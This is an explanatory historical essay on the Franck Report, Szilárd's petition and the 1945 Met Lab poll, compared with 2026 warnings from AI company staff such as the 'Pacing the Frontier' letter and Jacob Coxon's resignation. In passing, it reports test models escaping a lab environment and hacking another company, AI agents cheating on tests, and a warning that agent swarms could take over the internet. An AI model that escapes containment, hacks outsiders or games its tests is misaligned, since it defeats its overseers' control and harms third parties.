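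The petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Szilárd asked the physicist Edward Teller to help, but Teller refused in a letter, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought the only hope was to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for this purpose. He also thought that the accident of having built the bomb gave the scientists no right to a voice in its use, and that they should press for an end to secrecy so that the public could decide.

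Teller later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition, and that he was ashamed of having listened. Some accounts say Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found no evidence of a ban. Teller did not mention Oppenheimer in the letter, which reads as if Teller believed what he wrote. *Martian perspectives* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, contrasts the letter with Teller's later claims that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. The historian Robert Crease called those claims "truthy".

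Szilárd's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. He addressed the envelope to the President and asked that only the person authorised to open Truman's mail open it. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, who held it until 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to bomb. Nichols sent it to Groves, and Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Harrison put it in the secret file. When Gest found the envelope, someone had torn it open, and it bore no receipt marks.

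The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives as the reason that Stimson was still in Europe, but Gest notes that Stimson had returned on 30 July. In an internal memorandum of May 1946, the Interim Committee's secretary gave other reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was abroad. The secretary also described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war", but left out its conditions.

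### The July poll

While the petition was circulating, Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels, who was then running the Met Lab, to poll its scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes cast on 18 July, from about two thirds of the academic staff he polled. He left out the patent division and the Argonne laboratory, outside the city. Each person chose one of five procedures:

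| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
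| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping one bomb on a military target and then pausing, or setting one off where the Japanese could see it but few people would die. Nichols added those who chose this option to the 15% and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added them to the 26% in 1960 and concluded that 72% wanted a demonstration first, which Gest thinks is correct.

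Daniels took the questions from a letter by Compton. In his June note, Compton had used "military demonstration" to mean an attack, and he probably meant the same in the letter. The voters had not seen the note and may have understood the phrase differently. Even if they read it as Compton did, they had voted for giving Japan a chance to surrender after the first bomb, and the second fell three days after Hiroshima. When Washington asked for Compton's opinion on 23 July, he answered "My vote is with the majority", according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), and added that the bomb should be used no more drastically than surrender required.

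### Why the warnings had no effect

Much of the dissent passed through Compton. He had appointed Franck's committee, criticised its report in the covering note, helped write the panel's reply, commissioned the poll and accepted the petition for delivery. He was not hostile to the dissenters, and on 31 May he had himself raised the idea of a demonstration. But officials in Washington read the report alongside his objections, and American Diplomacy's *false dissenters* (2001) blames him for the myth that the report and the petition opposed any atomic attack. The channel led from Compton to Groves, whose plans the scientists were criticising. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded them. Szilárd later wrote a satirical story in which he is tried as a war criminal and the prosecutor has the petition struck from the record because Szilárd should have known better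 than to send it through Groves.

The scientists were also late. Franck's committee finished ten days after the Interim Committee's first recommendation, and Szilárd dated his final petition the day after the New Mexico test, when Truman was already at Potsdam. Secrecy caused part of the delay. Officials who wanted to go ahead could point to other scientists who agreed with them, including the four most senior advisers. Nichols used the poll this way. He recommended sending the papers to Truman, with suitable comments, because he thought that together they supported the existing plan and that forwarding them would keep the scientists within proper channels.

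A better channel might not have changed the outcome. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had direct access as a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June he broke with his colleagues and proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, but the plan stayed the same. Smith wrote that Bard also made his case to Truman in person, though Burr reports that Bard later denied any such meeting and that White House logs support his denial. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse it. Truman told his aide Clark Clifford years later that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. If that late recollection is accurate, secrecy denied the scientists a hearing for their argument about the postwar world, but it did not keep the idea of a demonstration from being considered.

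### What the scientists won and lost after the war

Once the government announced the bomb, the scientists could talk to newspapers and Congress. Szilárd immediately tried to publish his petition, but Groves had it classified as secret again. An officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension on the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

The Army could not keep the scientists quiet for long. In September 1945 people from the Met Lab founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, with John Simpson as chairman. In October Simpson and Rabinowitch argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public. In November groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York joined to form what soon became the Federation of American Scientists. The Chicago group began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December, and Rabinowitch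 edited it until he died in 1973.

The scientists first opposed the May-Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for running atomic energy in peacetime. Its drafters, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had attended a meeting of the Interim Committee (1945) on 19 July, before the public knew that the bomb existed. The bill allowed serving military officers to hold the top posts and set long prison terms for breaches of security. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it. Younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it, and it stalled. Scientists were as divided as they had been in June, with the same senior men on the other side, but this time the dissenters had a public audience and a Congress that had not yet decided, and they won.

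Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control that December. Szilárd told McMahon's Senate committee that dispersing American cities and industry would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, while the Soviet Union could do the same in two or three years. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to release the Franck Report. Wellerstein describes this request as part of the campaign for McMahon's bill. The officer who forwarded it noted that most of the information was already public, and supposed that the scientists wanted to show they had seen the problems coming. The Army required eight changes. Wellerstein can find no technical purpose for several of them, including the removal of a sentence on the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb. The *Bulletin* printed the censored text in May.

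Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army the following January. This was the scientists' clearest victory, but it was incomplete. According to Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear secrecy, senators had amended the bill in April to give the military an official role and to add a "draconian" secrecy provision. The scientists had opposed the May-Johnson bill partly over secrecy, but the act passed in its place allowed the death penalty for the worst offences.

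Some of them also faced personal consequences. Officials drew up lists of the Chicago petitioners, marked many as "Important" or "Not Important", and noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signers continued to work on weapons, either because they could not get security clearance or did not want to. Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilárd but found none.

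International control, which Franck's committee had cared about most, came closer to becoming government policy than the Chicago scientists could have expected in 1945. In March 1946 the State Department published a plan, written largely by Oppenheimer, for an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous materials and plants. Like the Franck Report, it relied on controlling materials rather than on secrecy. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to lead the negotiations, and Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union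 and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Distrust helped to defeat it, as Franck's committee had feared, but Stalin had also already ordered a bomb of his own, and the Americans were unwilling to give theirs up first.

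## How the precedent is used in the debate over warnings from AI company staff

Writers often compare AI with the atomic bomb, but few mention the Franck Report. Most refer to the Manhattan Project in general, and the largest public warning by AI company staff does not mention 1945.

### Who cites the scientists of 1945

In a 2026 post, Spicker, a blogger trained in physics, cites the report and Szilárd's petition in defending Anthropic's refusal to let anyone use its Claude models for weapons development or autonomous lethal systems. He reads the report as a claim that scientists should have a say in how others use what they build. But Anthropic could withhold its own product, while Franck's committee could not, because the Army already owned everything the Met Lab had made. Jennet Conant, whose grandfather James Conant sat on the Interim Committee, also mentions the report in an essay on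 Oppenheimer and AI for Alta, although she calls it a petition.

Others cite only Szilárd's petition. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* quotes it to oppose a US Department of Energy call for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI race. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the petition at more length in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Ord thinks the government made a large mistake when Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy, and that it should have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it. He also writes that the petition failed because it went through Byrnes, who opposed it, but he seems to confuse the petition with the memorandum that Szilárd had taken to Byrnes in May.

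Katja Grace wrote a case study of Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, to test whether he foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the main findings, which concern his earlier efforts. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, with little effect. He then persuaded colleagues to withhold sensitive results, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several countries to start nuclear programmes. In 1939 he and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, but the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the American project's later acceleration.

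That last finding weakens a popular example of a successful insider warning, the 1939 letter. In "The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity" (*The Atlantic*, 2023), the political scientist John Mark Hansen wrote that the letter launched the Manhattan Project. He discusses Franck, Szilárd and Rabinowitch but does not name the Franck Report. He draws three lessons from the Met Lab: nobody can take back scientific knowledge, governments can still regulate its effects, and civilians should decide how to apply it in an open democratic process. He thinks private ownership of AI research now shuts the public out much as Army secrecy did. Most of the successes he describes came after the war, and that emphasis fits the record better than treating the petition as a model of influence.

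Many comparisons are looser. Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the bomb's builders felt powerless to limit its use and that AI scientists are now raising similar alarms. A researcher in *Scientific American* is determined not to "repeat the nuclear weapons story". People who want faster AI development also use the analogy. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and that in 2025 the US Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

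### What writers conclude from the comparison

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a Common Dreams essay of 4 December 2026, draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. The events of 1945 only partly support this. The scientists had enormous influence over whether the United States got a bomb, but very little over its first use.

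The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) concludes in *Why would anyone build it?* that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is feasible, someone is extremely likely to build it. He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons its builders gave for continuing, and found several that AI developers now repeat. Some thought the discovery was inevitable. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it, but still favoured building it because Germany might build one. Other people could not quite believe in the danger. The chemist Frederick Soddy said as early as 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he thought this unlikely.

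The Met Lab's history supports Tallarita on one point, since the work went on after Germany's defeat. But Franck's committee wanted to influence how the government used the bomb, not to stop its development. So even if Tallarita is right that warnings will not stop people from building superintelligence, staff might still affect how companies test or release it.

Gibbons objects to the nuclear analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the harm follows directly. The head of an AI company also makes momentous decisions alone, but the company releases a general-purpose product, and much of the harm would come later, from people who misuse it. She grants that the comparison shows how dangerous it is to give one person so much power. Despite her objection, she wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to what many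 AI company employees want.

Ord listed other differences in 2022: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies rather than governments might lead the work. He hoped this would mean less of an arms race. That now looks less likely, because AI company staff describe intense competition between companies and between countries. Spicker adds that the bomb had one main purpose, while language models have many good uses, which makes them harder to hold back.

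Kim and Lesher, in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, object that duty drove the nuclear scientists, whereas greed drives AI. This oversimplifies the motives of AI researchers, some of whom have given up well-paid jobs over their concerns. But money does make a difference, because the Met Lab had no investors, while an AI company that slows down may lose customers to its rivals.

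### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, published a short open letter. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist.

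The signatories believe that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Stan points out that they want to make a slowdown possible later and are not asking anyone to slow down yet.

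The letter does not mention the Franck Report, the petition or the Manhattan Project. Two signatories made nuclear comparisons in personal comments on the website. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, to a runaway chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI's benefits and risks to those of splitting the atom.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company.

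Some signatories had doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another company, wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

It is hard to credit the letter with any government action so far. The US government had already intervened against particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had taken two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. It suggests that the letter's vague wording may reflect these interventions. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued by the sponsors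 of three state laws, called recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on tests and hacked companies "a warning shot". These incidents seem to have prompted the statement more than the letter did.

Washington was also hearing other advice from the industry that summer, including another open letter, which defended open-weight models, the kind anyone can download and run. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, read it as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, still called *Pacing the Frontier* the most important open letter in years, partly because so many employees were willing to sign it.

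### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

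Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. Coxon thought researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon believed that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it considered itself the only responsible company.

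The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal estimate, so it does not show how large the risk is. His admission that there is no plan yet is stronger evidence, because he leads the work and had little to gain from making it look unfinished.

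On 12 September, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, and he set out a plan for companies and governments. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, notes that Amodei spoke days after two former Anthropic researchers went public with their fears. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but it probably did not change Amodei's mind about the need to slow down, because he had already signed the July letter.

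Critics questioned how people talk about AI risk. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. This suspicion is more reasonable about executives, who may benefit when their products sound powerful, than about someone who gives up his career in the industry. Later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that a UN scientific panel on AI had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. It also mentioned an engineer who left Google DeepMind in July and thought it might already be too late to prevent human extinction.

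Others shared Coxon's wish for a slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 a group of AI researchers published a letter called "Right to Warn". According to VentureBeat, 11 of them were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. They asked companies to accept four principles: not to stop staff from criticising them over risks, to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

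Legislators have since turned part of this into law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids companies to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. This protection probably would not have covered a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, and it would not have protected his post on X because it does not extend to public disclosures.

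### How closely the cases resemble 1945

Franck's committee wrote to the Secretary of War, and Szilárd addressed the President. Either man's agreement might have been enough to change the plan, because the government owned the bombs. *Pacing the Frontier* also appeals to the US government, but its request is harder to grant because the government cannot slow AI development worldwide without the cooperation of other countries. However, AI company staff can appeal to more people, including their employers. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published ethical guidelines, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. It helped the protesters that Google could do this without anyone else's agreement.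 The success did not last, since Google staff were again signing a letter about military AI in 2026.

Secrecy was a much greater obstacle in 1945. Even after Japan's surrender, the Manhattan District, the Army office running the project, told Szilárd that the limits on releasing information had not changed. AI researchers must protect company secrets and may risk their careers, but they can describe a danger in general terms without breaking a wartime security rule. Outsiders can then question them, and other experts can support or correct them, which makes their warnings more likely to have influence but does not guarantee it. The Common Dreams essay on the Manhattan Project lists prominent public warnings about AI since 2014, including an open letter calling for a pause, and notes that the race has continued.

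The demands also differ. In 1945 an official could say yes or no to a demonstration, or to publishing surrender terms. The July signatories asked for work on tools that might never be used. This helped people with different views, including Sawyer, to sign, but it also lets a government agree without committing to slow anything down. Coxon's post was mainly an accusation, and gave officials even less to act on.

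AI company staff seem better placed than the scientists of 1945 to give their warnings in time. The Franck Report and Szilárd's petition both came after the Interim Committee's recommendation. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but, according to the Nuclear Museum, felt that the military had made its decision long before. AI companies and governments still have many decisions to make about training, testing and releasing models. However, there may be no event like the first bomb to mark the point when time has run out, and each new investment gives companies another reason to continue.

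The project's most senior scientists opposed the dissenters of 1945, whereas the July letter's signatories include company founders and chief scientists, so officials cannot dismiss it as the view of junior staff. But Amodei and his fellow executives are also responsible for the race they describe. They could slow their own companies, at some disadvantage to themselves, and the letter does not commit them to do so. Coxon did not have that power, but Hubinger's reply gave his warning more authority. Compton, by contrast, attached objections to the Franck Report when he sent it to Washington.

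The Met Lab scientists could leave the project, but they could not publish their reasons. Coxon resigned and gave his reasons publicly on the same day. This freedom to explain makes a resignation much more useful as a warning than it was in 1945, but the person who resigns loses access to the company's later plans and any say in its work. Hubinger stayed, and could publicly agree with a departing colleague while still leading the research they both considered inadequate.
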